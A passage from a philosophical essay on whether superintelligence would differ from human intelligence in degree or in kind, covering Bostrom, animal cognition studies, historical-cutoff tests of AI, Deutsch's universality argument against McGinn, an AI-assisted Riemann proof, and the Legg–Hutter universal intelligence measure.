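Bostrom then concedes that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, which seems to take back much of the distinction. A mind's indirect reach includes whatever it can get done by first building something else, and each form could in time build the others. The forms do differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks a mind can do itself. A speed superintelligence suits long chains of steps that each depend on the last, a collective one suits work that divides into parts, and a quality one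 can do things that are impractical for the other two.

The difference between a fast human-like mind and a better kind of mind matters even if the first can build the second and hand its problems over. One reason is that indirect reach does not measure intelligence. Bostrom recognises that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that people will one day build any of the three forms of superintelligence. One could extend his point to bacteria, which led to people given a planet and a few billion years, so this standard would put them in the same class as well.

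Getting something done is also different from being able to do it. Tone-deaf parents can raise a violinist, but they will not hear the music any better.

The concession matters much more to someone forecasting events. Suppose a human-like mind needs a thousand years of thought to design one that is better in kind. If it runs a million times faster than a person, people outside will see the two forms arrive less than nine hours apart. This is true only if a human-like mind can find the design at all. Vinge's fast dog could not, so equal indirect reach holds only above some level of ability. People who think that humans have already crossed the last threshold place that level just below us.

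### Quality without a unit

Quality is harder to include in the growth equation than speed or the number of workers. Ten times the speed and ten times as many workers both have definite meanings, but Grace thought it "not obvious" how to multiply quality by a factor, especially since a system can improve in several different ways. Without a definition of twice the quality, nobody can say whether doubling it would double the speed of progress.

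The historical record also doesn't show how many ordinary scientists it takes to match one great one. A commenter on Grace's notes estimated from four lists of significant advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves next to nothing. Another commenter attributed the decline to a shortage of easy discoveries, arguing that general relativity can only be invented once. The same figures could arise because only a few rare minds make great advances, because those minds have already made the easy ones, or because readers can only pay attention to so many great scientists at once.

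Bostrom's definition has a more basic problem: it looks circular. It defines a quality superintelligence as one that is "qualitatively smarter", and in practice quality means whatever improvement speed and numbers don't explain. Suppose a machine solves a problem that a million fast human minds could not. We would say it succeeded because it was better in kind, but our only evidence that it was better in kind would be that it succeeded.

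Specifying the new faculty beforehand, along with the tasks that require it, avoids this problem. This is easy for reading, because a teacher can describe the skill and test it on a text that the pupil has never seen. It is much harder for a faculty that nobody has. The difference between humans and other animals is an intermediate case, since psychologists have at least tried to name what the animals lack.

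### Degree and kind in animal minds

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, great as it is, is one of degree and not of kind. The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accept that many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one thing being larger than another. But they argue that only humans reinterpret such relations as abstract structures with roles to fill, which lets a person see that two situations have the same structure even when nothing in them looks alike.

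A standard test of this ability uses pairs of shapes. The animal sees two circles, then chooses between a pair of squares and a pair made up of a triangle and a star. Neither pair contains a circle, so only the relation "same" links the circles to the squares. Baboons learned a version of the task with sixteen small pictures in each display, but did much worse when there were only a few. Penn and his co-authors took this to mean that the baboons were comparing how varied the displays looked. An animal can perceive variety directly, as it does brightness, but a display of two pictures has little variety.

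The journal printed their article with replies from other researchers. Edward Wasserman, who had worked on the baboon experiments, defended continuity and argued that complex thought develops out of simpler abilities. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton pointed to birds, including rooks that had learned to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. One of the seven rooks applied its solution to tubes that looked different. Others accepted the gap but explained it differently. Gary Lupyan suggested that much of it comes from external symbols, and Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie made a similar case for language. Chimpanzees that have learned to use tokens for "same" and "different" succeed at matching relations.

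In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues, including Wasserman, reported that two hooded crows could match relations between pairs of items, though they had been trained only to match items that were alike. This is probably the best result against the line Penn and his co-authors drew. Still, nobody has found a crow that uses one abstract relation to learn a second, and a third from that, as children do at school. Crow and human abilities overlap on certain tasks, but the evidence so far doesn't show that more crow thinking would lead to anything like human thinking.

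The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. Penn and his co-authors describe the gap as "a significant discontinuity in the degree to which" humans and animals come close to an ideal symbol-using system. A discontinuity in degree may appear only because the intermediate cases are missing. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, and every species on the human side except our own is extinct. If researchers could test extinct species such as *Homo erectus*, they might find that the difference is gradual.

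A change of kind can be gradual, so evidence of gradual change would not prove that intelligence had changed only in amount. Learning to read is a change of kind, yet it takes a child months and doesn't happen at any single moment. Whether a change is gradual and whether it is a change of kind are often confused in the dispute about animals.

### More of the same brain

Fossil skulls suggest that brain size increased gradually in the human lineage. *Australopithecus* had a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres, *Homo erectus* typically around 900, and people today have about 1,350. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this lineage as evidence that intelligence does not become exponentially harder to improve. If it did, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken evolution far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*,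 but it did not take ten times as long.

He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The fossils are evidence against exponentially rising difficulty only if the second step was at least roughly as big a gain in intelligence as the first. Each step added about 450 cubic centimetres of brain volume, but equal growth in volume doesn't establish that the gains in intelligence were similar. The second step looks far larger if we judge it by what the species went on to do, but people did most of those things in the last few thousand years, without their brains growing.

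The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons and, in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third as large. If the human brain is mainly a larger amount of the same tissue, then evolution seems to have produced language and mathematics largely by adding more of that tissue.

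Increasing the size of a single mind can apparently bring about a change of kind, even though it looks like growth in amount. Size is a different sort of quantity from speed or the number of minds. Three chimpanzees have about as many neurons between them as one human, but together they aren't equivalent to a person, and three thousand probably wouldn't be either. The neurons need to be in one head, where they can all work on the same thought. In AI, a model with ten times as many connections is likewise not equivalent to ten copies of the smaller model, though an equation that counts only the workforce could treat them as the same.

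Brain size alone does not fully explain intelligence. By one count, the long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human, so the wiring must matter too. Even so, Yudkowsky is right that an AI could use its gains to give itself a larger or faster brain, which humans could not do with their gains from farming or science.

### What would count in a machine

Showing a change of kind in machines requires a task that a newer system can do and an older one cannot, even with every practical increase in the older system's time, memory and number of copies. Neither system may have seen the answer beforehand. People tend not to test the older system this thoroughly. If a new model solves a problem that last year's model failed on a single attempt, that shows little, because last year's model might have solved it given a thousand attempts.

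Recent mathematics shows how hard it is to tell from results alone whether a gain in intelligence is a change of kind. In November 2026 AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. A computer has checked the proof, but human experts had yet to understand it when Humphries (2026) described it a few days later in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*. The proof may rest on a new kind of idea, or on an enormous amount of the familiar kind of work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so it is also unclear how much of the thinking to credit to the machines.

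Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that requires a new idea. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said (*DeepMind CEO*, Asia Business Daily). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (Cheng 程, 2026) describes another version, in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's papers of 1905.

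The choice of date makes a large difference to how much a system would have to discover for itself. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. A system with all of this would still have to connect gravity with curvature and find the right equations, which took Einstein four years and several mistakes.

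The cutoff is there because an ordinary model's training data includes the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment on this problem. A 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in three historical episodes and two invented ones. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names, 48 percent with the names disguised, and 53 percent with the supporting statistics removed as well. Guessing would give 50 percent. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognizable even when the variables are renamed.

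### Models that have read only old books

Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, expects today's language models to fail Hassabis's test. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain what someone has observed. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, so Zahavy concludes that general relativity needed abduction. He accepts that a model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and that models can choose the most likely cause from a known list, as a doctor does with symptoms. But according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet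 put into words.

Several groups have tried something close to the test. Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a *Nature* report on these attempts. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of physical effects observable at the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it further. Most of its answers failed, and often it only imitated the style of old physics books.

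Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with a training cutoff at the end of 1930. They repeat Hassabis's question but report no attempt to answer it, and their model could not take the test because general relativity predates the cutoff. They did test it on Python programming, which its training data did not cover. After seeing some examples, the model wrote a few correct one-line programs. In one case it reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model also had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, because some later text had slipped into the training data.

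The failures are little evidence about whether machines can make this kind of leap, because the models are so weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several of them on hard multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing scores about 25 percent. A pre-1900 model, apparently Hla's, scored 23.9 percent. Their own model, with a cutoff of 1913, scored 27.9, and the 1930 model scored 35.6. A small modern model scored 51.6. Some of the gap comes from questions about things nobody knew in 1900, but a model that scores no better than chance on school science can't be expected to discover general relativity.

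There may not be enough text to train better historical models. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens, but only 0.13 percent come from scientific papers, and all are in English, though Einstein published in German. Levine and colleagues think they can find over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but a 1911 cutoff would leave fewer. Training the model afterwards to answer questions can also leak modern knowledge into it, because the usual methods rely on present-day people or models.

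In a more controlled experiment that doesn't involve history, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model learned something from the orbits but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The experiment separates prediction from understanding, which exam scores often don't distinguish. "We know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well", Mullainathan says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, but researchers also need a test of whether it has understood.

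Mullainathan thinks more highly of newer systems. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier, and Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance. The AI combined ideas from the existing literature, but it also introduced some small new abstractions. If small abstractions count, this is evidence against Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of the leap. In that case, perhaps a large leap consists of many small ones, and machines could make it gradually.

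A machine that passed Hassabis's test fairly would not necessarily be strongly superhuman. Einstein was human, so the machine would have gained a kind of ability that people already have, though earlier machines lacked it. A test for a kind of thinking beyond the human one would have to use a theory that people could not reach with any practical amount of time and help. People would then have to judge whether the machine's answer was right.

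## The view that humans have already crossed the last threshold

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that no theory is permanently beyond human reach. He holds that people are universal explainers, meaning that, given time and the right aids, they can understand anything that any mind can understand. On this view, a machine might think a million times faster than a person, or remember a million times as much, but it could not understand anything that people could not in principle understand too. Deutsch accepts that there is a gap in kind between humans and other animals, but he thinks it is the last such gap and that humans have already crossed it.

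In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that we could fall short in only two ways. If our brains are too slow or hold too little, computers can help, as pencil and paper already do. If no aid could help, Deutsch argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch thinks is no better than believing in the supernatural.

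### From computing anything to understanding anything

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, fits the argument into two sentences. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process as closely as one likes.
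2. Thinking is a physical process, so it is a form of computation.
3. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can run, though perhaps much more slowly.
4. The human brain is a general-purpose computer.
5. So a person with enough time and memory could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking.
6. So a person with enough time and memory could understand whatever the superintelligence understands.

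The claim that general-purpose computers can all run the same programs goes back to a theorem Turing proved in 1936. His imaginary machines read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal machine reads another machine's table from the tape and does whatever that machine would have done. Turing wrote out the table for a universal machine to show that one is possible.

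The claim about physical processes depends on the laws of physics as well as mathematics. A few people suspect that the brain uses unknown physics that no computer could imitate. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, Deutsch says he and most researchers in quantum computation find this implausible. Anyone who expects computers to become superintelligent probably has to agree with him, since otherwise it is hard to see how a computer could think at all.

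One system may be able to imitate another in principle but not in practice. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, for example, but a full description of just 300 quantum bits takes about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### What an ant cannot learn

People who think that no further change of kind lies ahead sometimes compare bees to machines with a fixed memory and humans to Turing machines, which never run out of tape. A machine with a fixed memory cannot check whether the brackets in a formula match if they can be nested to any depth, because at some depth it loses count. A Turing machine can, and that is a real change of kind. Nobody knows how to build anything that would go beyond a Turing machine in the same way, so engineers can only build faster machines with more tape. If the human mind is like a Turing machine, then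 an ordinary person is closer in kind to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee.

Universal computation takes very little machinery, which is a problem for this comparison. One universal machine has only four internal states and six symbols, while an ant has about 250,000 neurons. With the right wiring and enough external storage, an ant's nervous system could presumably compute anything a computer can. If being a general-purpose computer were enough to make something a universal explainer, an ant wired this way might be one too.

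Defenders of universality answer that the ant has the hardware but not the software. Nobody can teach an ant to follow the rules of a Turing machine, but a child can learn them in an afternoon. Deutsch makes a similar point about apes in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind despite its smaller memory. But the ape couldn't acquire that mind through lessons, the way people acquire new ways of thinking. Someone would have to make intricate changes to its neurons, which Deutsch thinks would be highly immoral.

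He also argues in the 2012 essay that the difference must be fairly small. Humans have the ability and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A small change can have an unlimited effect. Once people let the position of a digit determine its value, they could write every whole number with ten symbols, which made the system universal for whole numbers. But it could not express a half until someone extended it, and a person who knew only whole numbers would not have noticed anything missing. A mind might likewise be universal over everything it can conceive of and still leave something out.

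The reply about the ant improves the argument, but it also makes the argument depend on the difference between what people and ants can learn. Turing's theorem is about what a machine can compute and doesn't cover that difference.

### No theorem about learning

Turing could prove his result because he had defined "compute" exactly. "Understand" has no such definition, and nobody has proved that a universal learner can exist, let alone that people are universal learners.

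No computer program is universal at one precisely defined kind of learning, which is predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. The proof is that for any program that learns to predict such sequences, we can write a second program that runs the first, checks which digit it predicts next, and outputs the opposite. The first program will get every digit wrong, however long the sequence continues, even though a definite rule produces it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 against the hope of a universal inductive logic.

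The trick also challenges the idea of a last threshold. Someone could build a new learner that first predicts the contrary sequence, then switches to the old learner's method after its first mistake. It would eventually learn everything the old learner could, plus the contrary sequence, which the old learner could never learn. But the new learner has a contrary sequence too, so someone could repeat the improvement forever. Programs that learn to predict therefore have no highest level of ability, unlike general-purpose computers.

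Deutsch has a reasonable answer, because he distinguishes understanding from prediction. He told Patel that even if the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, people could still understand what kind of function it was. Similarly, a learner that could not predict the contrary sequence might understand how it works, since the rule takes only a sentence to explain. Each learner in the series is also only slightly better than the one before. Still, the proof shows that universality in computing does not guarantee universality in learning.

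The argument is also weak where it moves from carrying out a superintelligence's thoughts to understanding them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language. Searle meant this as an argument against thinking machines, but it also applies to a person who imitates a superintelligence with pencil and paper. She could carry out every step correctly without knowing what the thoughts were about. If anything understood them, it would be the superintelligence she was running.

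Besides his argument from computation, Deutsch relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. Deutsch concludes that anything that thinks must create knowledge in fundamentally this way, so a superintelligence would be doing what people already do. That may be true, but two minds can use the same method on very different guesses. If all of a mind's guesses came from a limited stock of concepts, it could criticise them forever without finding an explanation that required a concept outside that stock. Deutsch says that the whole space of ideas must be open to a general intelligence, but he hasn't shown that it is open to people.

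### Differences between people

Critics have asked at what IQ universality begins. If a person with an IQ of 100 has it and a person with an IQ of 90 does not, then ten points change what someone can understand in that range but only how fast they understand it everywhere else, which seems odd. If there is no such line, then universality comes in degrees, and a machine might have more of it than the cleverest human.

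Patel challenged Deutsch on this by citing a literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level and could not do things like total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, unless they had brain damage. He argued that in a group that large, the obstacle had to be what they had learned and wanted to learn. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had never wanted to learn a foreign language, but they learned one quickly once they had to emigrate.

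Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some trait that leads adults to treat them alike without realising it. This is possible, but he doesn't name the trait, and he usually objects to explanations that could account for anything. Even a large inherited difference in how fast people learn would not refute universality, though, because universality allows for any amount of time.

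Universality also has to be consistent with the long stretch of prehistory in which people invented very little. Deutsch believes that they could already think creatively, but that their cultures survived by being copied faithfully, so adults trained children out of wanting to do things differently. Small populations and the lack of writing might explain the slow progress just as well. Whatever the cause, if Deutsch is right that people crossed the last threshold so long ago, crossing it did not set off an explosion. Poor results would also be weak evidence about what any mind, including a machine, could do. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that research on artificial general intelligence had made no progress in six decades, but he thought that a single idea might be all that was missing.

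### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and humans can grasp some things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that humans can grasp everything.

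McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. We can't observe this link, because introspection makes us aware of our experiences but not of our brains, and examining a brain reveals cells and signals but no experiences. McGinn argued that we can't infer the link either, because the concepts we introduce to explain physical observations are always more physical concepts. He concluded that some property of the brain explains consciousness in an entirely natural way, but that we can't form the concept of it.

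Deutsch's reply to Rees leaves out this possibility. McGinn thinks consciousness has a natural explanation, which another kind of mind might even find easy, but he thinks we would need more than faster thinking to understand it.

When Patel asked about claims that consciousness is insoluble, Deutsch answered that a theory of what is impossible has to explain why it is impossible. Mathematicians can say that some propositions are undecidable because they have proved it. Without such an explanation, one could just as well claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute ago. This is a good answer to people who think it arrogant to suppose we can understand everything, but it is less good against McGinn, who does give a reason why we can't.

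It seems better to attack McGinn's reason. Physicists have introduced fields, curved spacetime and quantum states, none of which looks like anything people observe, so it is not obvious that explanations have to stay so close to observations. Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons because it can't ask about them, whereas people do ask about consciousness. But people may not be able to answer every question they can ask, and there may be other questions they can't ask.

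An accepted explanation of consciousness would defeat McGinn's example. It is harder to say what would count against Deutsch's view, because he can say that people need more time, however long they have failed to understand something. He told Patel that the view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

### Possible in principle, but not in a lifetime

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates what "more time" can mean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge also tried to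 produce a version for human readers. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), that version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

A mathematician who reads ten of these pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, on 250 days a year would finish in a hundred years. A hundred mathematicians could divide up the pages and finish in one year, but each would have read only a hundredth of the proof.

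A mathematician may be able to understand every page of a proof that takes a century to read, so in principle she could understand the whole proof, but in practice she will die before she finishes it. Deutsch would point out that technology can speed up her thinking, as it has done since people invented writing. But writing mostly gives people more memory, and it has not made anyone's neurons faster. A program could read the proof for her and report that it is correct, but she still wouldn't understand it. Patel, too, doubted that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain.

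Many people therefore compromise by saying that a large enough difference in degree acts like a difference in kind. A medieval lord who meets an army with gunpowder may be as intelligent as its commander, but he has no idea what is happening to him, and the fact that he could have learned chemistry won't help him.

Error rates are another example. A person who makes a mistake on 5 percent of steps will complete a hundred-step plan without one only about once in 170 attempts. A machine that makes a mistake once in 100 million steps will complete a million-step plan without one 99 percent of the time. The two differ only in their error rate, but the machine can carry out plans that the person could not even consider.

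However, the person can reduce her error rate by checking her work. If each check has a 5 percent chance of missing a mistake, six checks will miss fewer than two mistakes in 100 million. Six checks take six times as much work as one, which is practical, so the machine's advantage would be one of degree. But this calculation assumes that each check is independent of the others. People tend to miss the same mistake every time they look, and if they all share a blind spot, no amount of checking will find the mistakes in it.

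The compromise fits the definition of qualitative change, which concerns only what is practical. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand everything in principle, machines could still go through changes of kind in this practical sense. Some people conclude that his question hardly matters, because if a hostile machine can outplan everyone this year, it makes no difference whether its victims could have understood the plan after a million years of study.

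This seems right about conflict, where time is short, but less convincing about the rest of the future. If Deutsch is right, people can always ask a machine to explain itself and hope to understand the answer eventually. McGinn's view implies that we could never understand some explanations, however long the machine spent teaching us.

### Checking a proof before understanding it

Mathematicians knew that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct long before anyone could have read it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two groups that develop Lean and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. Independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers.

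A proof-checker tests whether each line follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier lines, which doesn't require understanding what the proof is about. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to make sure the theorem in the code is the one they meant. But for that they need to read only the statement and its definitions, which are tiny compared with the 17 million lines that follow. The checker is the clearest example of the gap in Deutsch's argument, because it went through every step of the proof and nobody thinks it understands the Riemann hypothesis.

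Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, thinks this kind of knowledge leaves out most of what mathematicians want. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) compares two treatments of the same problem. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. A complete proof in Klainerman's own field runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows how it works.

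An unreadable proof may be only an early version of a readable one. Deutsch would presumably expect mathematicians to reduce the 250,000 pages to a few hundred over the next twenty years. If they did, that would show that the length came from how the result was first proved, not from the result itself. But some true statements have no short proof, and nobody yet knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

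The proof may be so long because nobody understands it yet, including Claude, so it would also be a mistake to treat it as something that a machine understands and people do not. A mind that saw why the hypothesis was true could presumably explain it in fewer than 250,000 pages. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of his account, Alpöge began in a simpler mathematical setting and then steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The person who chose the problem can therefore already explain some of the proof.

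In a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch about a future model that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Quantum gravity is the century-old problem of combining quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Deutsch agreed that such a model would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he believes human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and much less about turning prompts into output. He does not seem to think that current systems are close. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists him as the speaker at a July 2026 discussion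 on the limitations of language models.

The amount of new mathematics may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any one proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once, and Klainerman complains that AI can write papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them. Proof-checkers can take over the checking, but mathematicians still have to understand the results themselves. Suppose a mathematician needs a month to understand each new result, and machines produce a thousand a month. She could understand any one of them, as Deutsch says, but she would have time for only one in a thousand. A thousand mathematicians could keep up if they divided the results among themselves and did nothing else, but they would still have to explain the results to one another.

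Klainerman also worries about where those mathematicians will come from. Doctoral students usually learn to do research by working through and extending other people's results, and AI can now do much of that for them. Even a universal explainer needs years of learning before it can explain anything difficult, and students who get their results from AI may never do that learning.

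## The view that higher intelligence is not one thing

An AI system that helps prove a famous conjecture may still miscount the mugs in a photograph. Whether it is more intelligent than someone who can count the mugs but can't follow the proof depends on how much each ability should matter. People who think "higher intelligence" is a loose name for many abilities doubt that this question has a correct answer. If they are right, it is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to go far past the human level.

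### Two systems and three tasks

Suppose that two systems take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 90 | 70 |
| Translation | 80 | 60 |
| Counting objects in pictures | 40 | 90 |
| Total with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 77 | 71 |
| Total with weights of 20, 30 and 50 percent | 62 | 77 |

X ranks higher with the first set of weights and Y with the second, though neither system's test scores change. A bank that mostly needs algebra would be right to prefer X, and a warehouse that mostly needs to count boxes would be right to prefer Y. Without weights, the question of which system is more intelligent has no answer.

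Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how finely the examiner divides each subject. With equal weights, Y wins by 73 to 70. If the examiner splits algebra into two tests, one on equations and one on inequalities, and both systems score the same on each half as they did on the whole, X wins by 75 to 72.5.

### Every environment at once

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) condenses dozens of definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. To avoid favouring a few tasks, Legg and Hutter include every task that a computer could set. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. A good agent guesses one head every time, unless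 the results suggest that the coins are biased.

Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
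- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. It depends on which computer runs the program, so one has to choose a computer in advance, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A ten-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an eleven-bit one has half that.

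There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Anyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth.

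An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom of the resulting order. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation ranks above Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, an imaginary agent of Hutter's, comes at the top. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human eyes and ears.

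This measure can therefore describe intelligence above the human level, and it describes the top of the scale more precisely than the human part. But AIXI and K are both uncomputable, so nobody can calculate the score of any interesting agent. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

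The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is some reason to be uneasy about that appeal, because a program that described a hospital or a courtroom would be enormously long, so nearly all of an agent's score comes from environments much simpler than the ones people care about.

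### The choice of reference machine

A reference machine is a bit like a programming language, since a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Suppose that on one machine environment A takes 10 bits to describe and environment B takes 12, so A has four times the weight. An agent that earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B then beats an agent with the opposite results by 3.7 to 1.3. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the second agent wins by the same margin.

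Changing the machine changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. That difference matters little when comparing the lengths of very long programs. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the length is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. They acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

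Hutter later helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a suitable choice of machine puts even AIXI at the bottom. With illustrative numbers, the proof goes like this:

1. Take AIXI, built for some ordinary reference machine, and look at its first action. Say it goes left.
2. Describe an environment in which any agent that starts by going left earns nothing forever, and any agent that starts differently earns the maximum forever.
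3. Choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and leaves the rest for all the others, in their old proportions.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

This only requires making the programs for all the other environments about ten bits longer, since 2^(−10) is roughly 0.001. In a similar trick, Leike and Hutter use an environment that punishes agents forever as soon as they do anything. An agent that does nothing then scores as almost the most intelligent of all. They conclude that intelligence measured in this way is "entirely subjective".

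They also say that such machines are unnatural and that nobody would choose one in good faith. But nobody has found a definition of a natural machine that settles the matter. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the result would then depend on which standard was chosen. Even a measure that includes every task requires someone to choose how much weight each task gets.

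### Learning from little

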